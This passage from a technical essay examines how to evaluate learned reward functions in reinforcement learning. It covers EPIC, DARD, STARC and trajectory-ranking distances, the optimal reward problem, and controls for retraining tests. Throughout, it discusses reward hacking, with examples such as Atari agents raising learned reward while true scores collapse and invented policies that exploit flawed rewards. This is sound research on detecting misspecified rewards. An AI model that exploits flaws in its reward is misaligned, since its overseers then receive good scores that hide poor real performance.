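For the four learned rewards in the table, the choice of D mattered much less. Each distance varied by less than a factor of two, and the rewards ranked in the same order in all three columns. Even in tests with deliberately poor coverage, such as confining the agent to a small region without the goal, the order changed for only one distribution. Mirage is artificial, but real learned rewards can have the same kind of flaw, as McKinney and colleagues showed when they found accidental high rewards outside the sampler's usual region.

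A coverage distribution also has practical advantages over an optimizer. Anyone can publish it as a file of transitions, and trying another one takes little time. For a set of simple hand-written rewards, Gleave and colleagues got a rough estimate of EPIC in 17 seconds. An experimenter can therefore report distances for many distributions, including some drawn from half-trained policies, in less time than one retraining run takes.

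### DARD and impossible transitions

Step 1 of EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it includes transitions that cannot happen. In the deterministic grid, 288 of the 324 combinations of state, action and next state are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A hand-written reward may have a sensible value for such a transition, but a learned reward was not trained on anything similar, so its value is arbitrary and still goes into the distance calculation.

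Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment's dynamics to choose the next states:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S′, A, S″) ]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. The correlation and conversion steps are the same as in EPIC. The last term still pairs states that might not follow each other, since S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but both are near the original transition. Wulfe and colleagues found that learned rewards were not very sensitive to this mismatch.

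"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tests DARD on a navigation task with several agents and on a simulated robot arm. It reports that, for learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC did. However, DARD's comparison depends on the dynamics in its model. EPIC deliberately includes impossible transitions because they may become possible when the environment changes. DARD makes more sense when the new policy will face roughly the dynamics under which the reward was learned.

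Skalse and colleagues criticize DARD because nobody has proved a regret bound for it and because impossible transitions can still affect it. In their counterexample, the agent moves through three states in a fixed loop, whatever actions it takes. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition but differ on the impossible ones. All policies earn zero under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between the rewards is positive.

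### What STARC proves

In a fixed environment, changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching A and 0 for reaching B gives the same expected reward as 0.5 for reaching either. EPIC treats these as different rewards, which is reasonable only if the probabilities may change.

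Skalse and colleagues defined a family of distances, called STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison), that ignore this change along with shaping and scaling. One version fixes a policy π, such as random behavior, and replaces the reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ V(S′) ]

where S′ is the random next state and V(s) is the return that π earns from s. The result is how much better or worse action a is than what π usually does in s. Dividing by a norm then removes the scale, and the distance is the size of the remaining difference. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

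The proofs concern regret, the true return lost by using one policy instead of another. Take any two policies π₁ and π₂ such that the learned reward rates π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≤ U × (highest true return − lowest true return) × distance

for some constant U that depends on the environment and the metric but not on the two rewards. In the other direction, there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such pair of policies loses L × (highest − lowest) × distance or more.

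The upper bound holds even if neither policy is optimal, so it also applies to the partly trained policies that experiments produce. If training raised the return under the learned reward above the starting policy's, the return under the true reward cannot have fallen by more than the bound, whatever the algorithm. Gleave and colleagues stated EPIC's bound only for optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues extended it to other pairs of policies, but it still depends on the norm of the true reward instead of the range of returns. Adding a large potential-shaping term to the true reward leaves the EPIC distance and the regret unchanged, but it can make that norm, and therefore the bound, arbitrarily large.

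The lower bound is easier to misread, because Skalse and colleagues call a small STARC distance necessary and sufficient for low regret but mean the worst regret over all pairs of policies. In the earlier example, the user's ranking is A, B, C and the learned reward's is A, C, B. The learned reward's optimal policy goes to A and has no regret, but the distance is still positive because the learned reward ranks C above B. A large distance therefore shows that optimizing R̂ could do harm from some starting point, but a policy trained on R̂ may still do well.

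The theorems also don't specify the sizes of U and L, so an experiment has to show how well the distances work in practice. Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. They measured regret between optimal policies, which excludes training failures.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
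| STARC, same norm as EPIC | 0.856 |
| STARC, sum of absolute values as norm | 0.873 |

All of these predict reward error fairly well, and STARC does so best. But the choice of norm can matter more than the choice of method. With a different pair of norms, EPIC's way of removing shaping gave a correlation of only 0.052.

In large environments, the estimates are much rougher. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been zero, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with an extra target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward's negative. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly but were too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

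The version in the formula also requires computing V. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) objects that this is an iterative procedure that can take about as much computation as learning a policy. In a large environment, the experimenter has to train a neural network to estimate V and choose its learning rate and stopping point. This is still easier than a retraining test, since π stays fixed and training doesn't have to discover good behavior.

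### Low test error and high regret

A simpler check is to measure the learned reward's average error on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any test error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error while the policy that is optimal under it has high regret.

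These two results are compatible because "sufficiently low" depends on the data distribution. Suppose a reward model overestimates the reward by 10 on a transition that makes up one millionth of the test data, and is correct everywhere else. Its average error is 0.00001. If an agent can repeat that transition forever, the error adds 10 per step, or 1,000 in discounted learned return with γ = 0.99.

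When the data cover every transition, the same arithmetic bounds the reward error. If the average error is ε and the rarest transition has weight w, no single error exceeds ε/w. A policy's learned and true returns then differ by at most ε/(w(1 − γ)), and the reward error is at most twice that. With uniform data on the 324 combinations and γ = 0.99, keeping the reward error below 1 requires an average error below about 0.000015. In a larger environment, w is smaller, so the average error must be even lower.

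Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training includes a KL penalty. They also caution that their analysis covers the worst case. It proves that harmful reward models with low test error exist, but an actual learning algorithm may seldom produce one. Measuring how often it does requires experiments, such as those by McKinney and colleagues in small grids.

### Ranking whole trajectories

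Another approach compares how two rewards rank complete trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which applies Kendall's rank correlation with an adjustment for ties. In the notation that *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) also uses,

TAC = (P − Q) / √[ (P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀) ]

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ and Y₀ count the pairs that are tied in only one of the rankings.

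The paper's example is a self-driving car whose reward gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

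Unlike EPIC, TAC can use a person's ranking of trajectories in place of the true reward. In the Hungry Thirsty gridworld, coefficients from 12 trajectories agreed closely with those from 1,200, so the person may not have to rank many. But the trajectories in each pair must have the same distribution of starting states, because otherwise potential shaping can change their order.

A small user study gives some evidence that TAC predicts training results. Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards, and a choice counted as correct if the chosen reward trained better policies, averaged over three algorithms and many hyperparameter settings. The practitioners were right 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93 percent when they also saw the TAC coefficients. Averaging over algorithms and settings gives a better standard than a single retraining run, but the study used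 one small gridworld and reward pairs that the researchers selected.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill used TAC as their main measure of success in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (September 2026). Their method learns a reward from preferences between imagined trajectories, and they tested it on the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulations. In one glucose task, the learned rewards had an average TAC of 0.85, compared with 0.27 for rewards that a language model wrote directly from the same description.

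They considered scoring optimal policies for the learned reward instead, but decided against it because training any policy in these simulations takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal one is infeasible. They also argue that TAC measures how a reward ranks all the trajectories, while a retraining test evaluates only the highest-ranked behavior. They add that they aim to produce aligned rewards rather than rewards that can train policies.

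The TAC weights every pair equally, which is a drawback because optimization depends most on the top of the ranking. The 500 trajectories used in this study form 124,750 pairs. Suppose a learned reward ranks the trajectories correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 499 pairs are wrong, so the TAC is 0.992, but an agent using this reward to choose among the 500 would pick the worst.

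The source of the trajectories matters here as much as the coverage distribution does for EPIC. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took theirs from a policy at various stages of training on the true reward. That training does not reward the policy for exploiting flaws in the learned reward. In the traffic simulation, for example, the policy may never stop a car on the highway ramp, which is the exploit Pan and colleagues found. Collecting trajectories that include such exploits would mean training a policy on the learned reward, which is a retraining test. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) computes TAC on trajectories encountered during training, so its coverage depends on the training run.

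For language models, ranking accuracy is almost the same measure as TAC. Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the TAC of 0.67 in the car example corresponds to an accuracy of 83 percent. Accuracy is only weakly linked to training results in language models, so the same may be true of TAC.

### The missing true reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC measure the distance between two rewards, so an experimenter needs R or a substitute to evaluate R̂ with them. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends distance measures when data with true rewards are available.

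EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so they can bound the error introduced by comparing a learned reward with a substitute for the true reward. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, then the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward, provided all the distances use the same coverage distribution. This bound is useful when the true reward is difficult but possible to evaluate. It can't be calculated when the true reward exists only in people's minds, because the substitute's distance from it can't be measured.

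Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other in that case, since a result that several methods reach independently is more likely to be right. But methods that learn from the same data can share its gaps. If no demonstration goes near a dangerous area, all the learned rewards may be too high there.

### Distance and ease of training

All these measures also leave out how easy a reward is to learn from, which the distances do by design. In the 60-state corridor, the STARC distance between the goal reward and the step penalty is zero, although Q-learning learned much faster from the step penalty. In PointMaze, the preference reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward was under every coverage distribution Gleave and colleagues used, but policies trained on the preference reward did better in the changed maze.

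The most recent evidence is from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), which studied systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains policies on it and revises it over several rounds. The paper measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward that comes with the task, for four such systems on 14 robot control tasks. The rewards were much closer to the reference than random ones. On ten manipulation tasks, for instance, three of the systems had distances of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards.

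Within each task, however, the distance hardly predicted how well the trained policies did. The pooled rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on the others, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on some tasks. The rewards also did not generally move closer to the reference over the rounds.

Differences in ease of training could explain this, but so could the way the study used EPIC. The transitions came from a competent policy, so flaws elsewhere would barely have affected the distance, as with Mirage. The study also measured only the best reward from each round, which left out the very bad ones that would be easiest to detect. On the manipulation tasks, the score was the share of successful episodes, but the reference reward also gave credit for intermediate steps such as reaching and grasping. A reward could therefore differ from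 the reference and still be just as good at producing success. Retraining with a stronger optimizer would help distinguish these explanations, since differences due only to ease of training should then shrink.

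## What it means to say that transfer success is relative to the optimizer

Reward distances leave out how easy a reward is to train on, while retraining scores include it. Some of AIRL's rewards did badly in a new maze when PPO trained on them and well when SAC did. It is tempting to conclude that calling a reward good means nothing until someone names the optimizer. That conclusion runs together two different claims:

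- every retraining result depends on an optimizer;
- there is no optimizer-independent fact about whether a reward is good.

The claim about results is true because the test's score is J_R(A(R̂, M)), which nobody can compute without choosing an optimizer A.

The claim about facts does not follow, because the reward error, J_R(π\*) − J_R(π̂\*), does not depend on A. Fixing the environment, the discount factor and a rule for ties gives the reward error a single value. Nobody can compute that value for a simulated robot, but this only limits what experimenters can find out.

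Training can also uncover facts about a learned reward that do not depend on the optimizer. In three Atari games, agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues earned more and more learned reward while their game scores collapsed. A different optimizer might have missed these bad policies, but the frozen rewards would still rank them above better play.

The claim about facts is more plausible if "good" means "easy to train a policy on". In the 60-state corridor, a penalty for each step worked better than a reward at the goal for Q-learning with values initialized to zero, although both rewards rank all policies identically. Whether a reward is good in this sense depends on the optimizer. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "good" means, and it helps to specify what the reward has to do and for which optimizer.

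### Four standards for a good reward

In the invented cleaning robot example, whether transfer counts as a success depends heavily on the standard used. The table gives true returns for the robot's weak optimizer and for one strong enough to find each reward's optimal policy.

| Standard | Good reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one named optimizer (the weak one) | 40 | 70 |
| Average over users, half with each optimizer | 67.5 | 40 |
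| Worst case over the two optimizers | 40 | 10 |
| Success with an ideal optimizer | 95 | 10 |

If a reward succeeds with one named optimizer, a user knows what to expect from that algorithm with the same settings and environment. A company that will train one model once, with code it has already chosen, may need nothing more. A flaw in the reward that its optimizer cannot exploit does no harm until someone changes the code. But success with one optimizer is a poor basis for comparing algorithms. Booth and colleagues give the example of removing one component of an algorithm to see whether it helps. If someone tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm.

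An average over optimizers suits someone who publishes a reward for many people to train on. Booth and colleagues formalize it by calling a reward optimal for a distribution of learning contexts (algorithms, hyperparameters and environments) if policies trained on it have the highest average true return. The result depends on the distribution. If a fraction w of users has the strong optimizer, the cleaning rewards average

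40 + 55w for the good reward and 70 − 60w for the flawed one

The good reward is the better choice only if w is above about 26 percent. A flawed reward could therefore be the better choice this year but become the worse one as more users get stronger optimizers. An average can also hide a failure with one optimizer. A reward that scores 90 with nine optimizers and 0 with a tenth averages 81, which is higher than the average of a reward that scores 75 with all ten.

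Someone who can't control how others will train on a reward, or can't tolerate even one bad policy, might prefer a worst-case standard, which requires a minimum true return from every optimizer up to a stated strength. The standard also needs a lower limit on strength, because every reward, including the true one, would fail with an optimizer that never updates the policy. One way to set that limit is to consider only policies that earn more learned reward than the starting policy.

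Even then, hardly any reward can guarantee that true return never falls. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Suppose an agent chooses once between A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and learned rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The learned reward ranks the three options correctly, and its optimal policy is perfect. But compare these two policies:

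| Policy | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose B | 1 | 1 |
| Choose A 45% of the time and C 55% of the time | 1.35 | 0.9 |

An agent that moves from the first policy to the second gains learned return and loses true return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the general theorem, which applies to any set of policies that contains an open set (roughly, one that includes all small variations on some policy). If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, they must rank all the policies identically.

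Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. According to the paper's corrected version of a second theorem, every reward then has a non-constant unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently, as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. But the existence of such a partner is no evidence that a particular learned reward is one. A practical worst-case standard therefore has to tolerate some loss, as the STARC bounds do, or cover only a limited list of policies. Experiments can't fully establish that a reward meets a worst-case standard, because an untested optimizer could do worse than all the tested ones.

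Success with an ideal optimizer is the only one of these standards that doesn't depend on A, since it is judged by the reward's optimal policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this standard to define a hackable reward. A substitute reward that correlates with the true one under a base policy, such as typical human driving, is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy for the cleaning robot has a true return of 30, the flawed reward is hackable, even though the weakly trained policy has a much higher true return than that.

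The ideal standard is more useful to people who expect to reuse a reward for years with better and better optimizers than to people whose agents will never get close to the optimum.

### The true reward in a form too sparse to learn from

Suppose a robot has to make 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row and gets a reward of 1 only at the end. The learned reward is an exact copy of the true one. If the robot chooses at random, it succeeds once in about a million episodes. In 10,000 episodes, it has only a 1 percent chance of seeing a reward, so a retraining test of that length will almost certainly score the learned reward near zero, even though it is perfect.

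The reward fails with this named optimizer and passes with an ideal one. It does well on average across optimizers only if enough of them explore systematically. It also passes a worst-case test restricted to policies with a higher learned return than the starting policy, because any gain in learned return is an equal gain in true return.

Potential shaping could add credit for each correct choice, which would make training much easier without changing the optimal policy. The shaped and sparse rewards define the same task, so a criticism that applies only to the sparse one is about its training signal.

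*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) illustrates the same difficulty with a chess program. A designer who wants the program to win as often as possible could reward it only for winning, but that feedback is very sparse. Also rewarding it for taking the opponent's queen might help, even though the designer doesn't care about queens. Unlike potential shaping, this bonus could change the best strategy, since the program might delay checkmate to win a queen.

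### A flaw that no feasible optimizer can reach

Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives a million points to an agent that types one particular string of 20 lowercase letters. An ideal optimizer would type the string over and over and earn no true reward, so the learned reward fails completely by the ideal standard.

There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, and an agent trying a billion per second would need around 600 billion years to try them all. Any real optimizer that guesses blindly will miss the flaw, so the reward is good for practical purposes, and it passes the other three standards as long as the worst-case standard states a physically possible strength.

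That verdict assumes that the agent can only guess. If the learned reward gave a little credit for each correct letter, an agent could find the string in at most 520 attempts, 26 for each position. The string might also be in a file that the agent can read, or in a language model's pretraining data. A flaw that random behavior is unlikely to reach is therefore not necessarily unreachable. PPO found the mirage state in PointMaze even though it was hard to reach at random.

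### Two optimizers that each miss the other's flaw

Optimizer strength may not be a single scale. For example, one optimizer might explore widely with a small network, while another explores narrowly with a large one. One learned reward is too high in a distant cell, where the agent only has to stand still. Another is too high for a complicated sequence of movements close to the usual route. Both optimizers get a true return of 90, or 10 if they exploit a flaw.

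| | Distant cell | Complicated movement |
|---|---|---|
| Wide exploration, small network | 10 | 90 |
| Narrow exploration, large network | 90 | 10 |

The wide explorer finds the distant cell but can't learn the complicated movement, while the large network learns the movement but never visits the cell. Neither optimizer is stronger in general, because each reaches a higher learned return than the other on one of the rewards.

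One optimizer could be called at least as strong as another if it reaches at least as high a learned return on every reward in some class. This gives only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. For example, an optimizer with wide exploration and a large network might beat two others that remain unranked relative to each other.

Results from Pan and colleagues suggest that the same problem occurs in practice. In Riverraid, the true return fell with longer training under one reward, but they did not list that reward among those for which larger networks caused a drop. Giving two optimizers the same training budget equalizes the number of steps they take, but not how widely they explore or what they can learn.

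A worst-case standard "up to a stated strength" therefore has to specify what it limits, such as exploration, network size and number of steps. Testing a high level of each separately isn't enough. A learned reward could score a complicated movement in a distant cell too highly, and neither optimizer in the table would find that flaw, but one with their combined abilities would.

### The optimal reward problem

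Research on the optimal reward problem shows that the reward that leads a limited agent to the highest score is often different from the true one, so a good score with a flawed reward need not be an accident. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) considers how evolution shapes animals' rewards. It distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which evolution judges the agent. The optimal reward for a given agent is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness.

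In artificial agents, the designer's own reward takes the place of fitness. In the notation used for the retraining test, the optimal reward is

R′ that maximizes J_R(A(R′, M))

averaged over environments if there are several. This is exactly the score that a retraining test reports. A researcher who searches for the learned reward with the best score is therefore solving the optimal reward problem for A, and the answer need not be R.

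Singh and colleagues demonstrated this in the original version of Hungry Thirsty. The agent lived for 75,000 steps, and its fitness was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry. They tried 3,240 rewards with Q-learning, using the best of several learning and exploration rates for each reward. The best reward gave the agent −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. Thirst had no direct effect on fitness, yet every reward that beat the best reward based only on fitness penalized thirst.

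Fitness peaked when that penalty was 0.04, and some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat enough. The optimal reward thus compensates for a particular learner's difficulties and needs careful tuning.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) shows how the benefit of an alternative reward depends on the agent's limits. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and each time it eats, a new worm appears in another corridor. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The alternative rewards add a bonus for actions the bird has not tried recently in its current state.

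In one experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With no planning it moved at random, so the reward made no difference. With eight or more steps it could always find a way to the worm, and no other reward could improve on the designer's. In between, the bonus helped considerably, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further.

In another experiment, the bird could plan as far as it liked but could see the worm only when standing on it.

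| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.0060 |
| Planner with the designer's reward | 0.0000086 |
| Planner with the best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Agent that also keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 |

With the designer's own reward, the planner ate about 700 times less often than a bird moving at random. The planner wrongly treated its observations as a complete description of the world, while random moves kept the other bird searching. With the best reward, which put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on trying neglected actions, the same planner ate about 65 percent as often as the agent with a memory.

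These values would be strange for someone who cares only about worms. Sorg describes an even stranger case, Fish-or-Bait. The designer values eating a fish at 1 and eating a worm at 0.04, so a fish is worth 25 worms. Worms are easy to find, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm to the water without eating it.

A Q-learning agent took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With 12,000 to 25,000 steps in total, it could learn to fish but had too little time left to benefit. The best reward found for such an agent strongly rewarded eating worms and penalized eating fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. When the agent had 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favored eating fish and penalized eating worms, so that the agent wouldn't eat its bait.

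Sorg also tested whether adding a constant to the designer's reward was enough, a change that keeps fish above worms. With the best constant, the agent switched to fishing only when it had about 40,000 steps. The switch also came later if the agent took more random actions, because it ate its bait more often. The optimal reward therefore depends on the exploration rate and the training budget as well as the task.

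These experiments used small grids and rewards with only a few adjustable numbers, so they don't show how large the effect is for modern algorithms. The guarantee is more general but rather weak. If an exact search includes the designer's own reward, the best reward it finds cannot score lower than the designer's. If the agent is unlimited, that reward can't score higher either, because an agent given the designer's reward already behaves optimally for the designer.

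### From transfer success to the demonstrator's values

Researchers who learn a reward from demonstrations often hope to recover what the demonstrator values. The optimal reward problem is one reason to be cautious about treating a new policy's success with that reward as evidence that they have. If someone had judged Fish-or-Bait rewards by their scores with a budget of 20,000 steps, the highest-scoring reward would have suggested that the designer likes worms and dislikes fish.

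A good score is stronger evidence that a learned reward is right when fewer wrong rewards would also score well. Suppose 20 percent of learned rewards match the demonstrator's values and 90 percent of those pass the test. If 60 percent of the other rewards also pass, a pass raises the probability of a match only from 20 to 27 percent. If only 10 percent of the others pass, it rises to 69 percent. Testing in a changed environment is useful mainly because more of the wrong rewards should fail.

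A reward learned from preferences can be wrong and still pass the test. The usual model assumes that people choose the segment with more total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if they instead choose the segment with less regret, meaning better decisions. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available.

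This function is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. An agent that treats it as a reward and always takes the best action gets a return of zero, which no policy can beat. The learned function therefore passes a retraining test in the same environment if training succeeds, even though it is not the person's reward. The paper investigates whether this helps explain why the usual method works so well in practice despite its poor model of how people choose. If the dynamics change, the best action in a state may change too, and the function can then mislead the agent.

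Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) make a related point about hand-written rewards in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that drives over grass and dirt, and never thinks of lava. A reward that ignores lava and one that penalizes it lead to the same behavior where there is no lava. They argue that the robot should treat rewards as equally likely if they would produce similar behavior in the environment the engineer designed the reward for.

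Likewise, testing a learned reward by moving the robot to ten new maps with only grass and dirt would not show whether the demonstrator minds lava. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that rewards learned from preferences could have minimal test error and still fail in unfamiliar states.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast inverse reward design with the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues. In both, the reward differs from what the designer wants, but in the optimal reward problem a capable designer chooses it to suit a limited agent, while in inverse reward design the difference comes from the designer's mistakes. A retraining score does not distinguish a reward designed to help a weak agent from one that is wrong by accident and happens to help.

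This matters little to someone who only wants good behavior from a particular agent, but it matters to anyone who reads the reward to learn what a person cares about or plans to give it to a more capable agent. A large bonus for neglected actions would distract the more capable agent from eating worms.

### When success and failure are informative

A high true return is good evidence for a learned reward if training continued until the learned return stopped rising, at a level at least as high as any other known policy reaches. Training should also use several optimizers that differ in how they explore and what they can learn, since any one of them may miss a flaw. The true return must come from a source that does not share the learned reward's errors. Under these conditions, any remaining flaw that matters in the training environment must be one that every optimizer missed. The result is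 only weak evidence about other environments.

A low true return can be even more informative than a high one, but only if the learned return is high. If a trained policy has a higher learned return than a policy known to be good, but a lower true return, the learned reward ranks the two wrongly, and later success with another optimizer cannot change that ranking. The reward's optimal policy may still be good, because stronger training might find a third policy that does well on both rewards.

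Failure under weak training shows very little about the reward. The robot with 20 choices to make would fail even with the true reward, and the bird did worse than random even with the designer's own reward. Success under weak training is enough for someone who plans to use exactly that training, but the cleaning robot shows that it does not rule out a serious flaw in the reward.

### The objection that every measurement needs an instrument

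Someone might object that every measurement depends on the instrument used. A temperature reading depends on the thermometer, but nobody concludes that temperature is relative to thermometers or that measuring it is hopeless.

The objection is right that a quantity can be real even when its measurement depends on the instrument, and reward error can be a fact for the same reason. But people trust thermometers and scales because they usually know which way the errors go. A cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea, so the reading is too low. A scale that always reads 2 grams too high still puts objects in the right order, and anyone can subtract the 2 grams.

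In a retraining test, we usually don't know even the direction of the error, because optimization can raise or lower the score. Weak training made the good cleaning reward look worse and the flawed one look better, so no single correction could have fixed both scores.

If the learned reward differs from the true one only by scaling and potential shaping, imperfect training can only lower the score. But an experimenter who already knew this about the learned reward would not need the test.

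A control run on the true reward is not enough to calibrate the test, as the preference reward in PointMaze showed. Calibrating it properly would take many rewards that resemble the learned ones and have known optimal policies. Researchers can get these in small grids, where a solver is available, but the retraining test is least necessary there.

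## How to design a test that separates bad rewards from bad training

An experimenter who can't calibrate a retraining test can still learn a lot about why a policy scored badly. Suppose a new policy trained on a learned reward has a true return of 40 in a task where the best possible return is 100. The controls below rule out explanations for that score one at a time.

### Training on the true reward

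The optimizer may be unable to do the task at all. To check, the experimenter trains other policies on the true reward, in the same environment and with the same algorithm, settings, network and number of steps. If these control runs also score near 40, the experimenter learns almost nothing about the learned reward from the test. If they reach 90, the optimizer can do the task, and the low score is at least partly due to the learned reward. That reward may have a bad optimal policy, or it may be harder to optimize than the true reward.

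*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses such a control to put its results on a common scale:

scaled return = (return − return of reference policy) / (return of control − return of reference policy)

All three returns are true returns. The reference policy is an existing policy of modest quality. It scores 0 on this scale, and the control scores 1. If the reference policy earns 20 and the control earns 80, a new policy that earns 65 scores 0.75. But if the optimizer is weak and the control earns only 50, the same policy scores 1.5, so a report should give the unscaled returns too.

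The comparison with the control is also unfair if the learned reward's input omits something the true reward depends on. To avoid this problem, McKinney and colleagues used a version of HalfCheetah that adds the robot's horizontal position to the observations. The true reward depends on forward speed, which a network can compute from two successive positions. In the standard version, even a perfect learning method might not have reproduced the true reward exactly.

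For language models, the experimenter also needs the starting policy's true score, because a pretrained model may score well even if training on the learned reward had no effect.

### Scoring a reference policy by both rewards

Control runs don't show whether training succeeded on the learned reward itself. To check that, the experimenter needs the new policy's learned return, which takes almost no extra work to get because training already computes the learned reward at every step. The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so the experimenter has to compare this return with the learned return of another policy, preferably one known to be good, such as the expert or the sampler.

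The table shows two new policies with the same true return, alongside a reference policy. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50 | 90 |
| Undertrained policy | 30 | 40 |
| Exploiting policy | 65 | 40 |

The undertrained policy earns less learned reward than the reference policy. A policy with a learned return of at least 50 exists, but the optimizer didn't find one, so training failed to optimize the learned reward.

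The exploiting policy earns more learned reward than the reference policy, although its true return is 50 points lower, so the learned reward ranks the two policies wrongly. The learned reward would also be wrong if the two learned returns were equal, because it would fail to distinguish a good policy from a much worse one.

A policy's failure to optimize the learned reward does not show that the reward is good. With a stronger optimizer, the undertrained policy might reach a learned return of 55 and a true return of 95, or a learned return of 80 and a true return of 10. The measurements in the table are consistent with either outcome.

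A further test is to start a new run from the reference policy and train it on the frozen reward, so that the policy doesn't have to discover good behavior from scratch. If the learned return rises, say from 50 to 70, while the true return falls from 90 to 30, the reward is flawed. If both returns stay about the same, training found no flaw near the reference policy, but there may be one further away.

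A new policy can also earn less learned reward than the reference policy but more true reward, say 40 learned and 95 true. In that case, training failed to optimize the learned reward, and the learned reward also ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The new policy's high true return makes the learned reward look better than it is.

A reference other than an expert or a sampler can also work. In the disabled ant experiment by Fu and colleagues, the policies trained on the true reward would have made a good reference. If they also earned more learned reward than the policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward, then TRPO failed to optimize the learned reward. If they earned less, the learned reward ranked the worse gait higher.

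### Getting the comparison right

The comparison should use the quantity that training maximized. Suppose a language model trains with a KL penalty of 0.05 per nat. The new policy has an average learned score of 0.8 and is 2 nats from the starting policy, so its penalized score is 0.7. A reference policy has an average learned score of 1.0 but is 10 nats away, so its penalized score is 0.5. The new policy is better at the task the optimizer was given, and the penalty kept it from reaching a higher learned score. Comparing the unpenalized scores would make it seem that training had failed.

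Normalization can also distort the comparison. McKinney and colleagues normalized the learned reward while training the relearner, using statistics that changed during training. Normalized returns from two runs, or from two stages of one run, may therefore be on different scales. Scoring every policy after training with the raw output of the frozen reward is safer. If training also clipped the reward, the experimenter should apply the same clipping when scoring every policy.

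Averaging the runs before comparing them with the reference policy can hide a flaw in the reward. Suppose five new policies train on one reward, and the reference policy again has a learned return of 50. Two of the new policies exploit the reward, with learned returns of 80 and true returns of 10. The other three are undertrained, with learned returns of 20 and true returns of 60. The average learned return is 44, below the reference, so the experimenter would blame training and miss the two runs that exposed the flaw.

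### Several optimizers and whole training curves

A single optimizer can miss a flaw in the reward or get stuck, so a thorough test uses a few optimizers that learn and explore in different ways. At least one run should explore more widely than usual, for example with a bonus for unfamiliar states. A test of one frozen reward might give these invented results, with the same reference policy as before.

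| Optimizer | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 35 | 55 |
| SAC | 52 | 88 |
| PPO with an exploration bonus | 85 | 15 |

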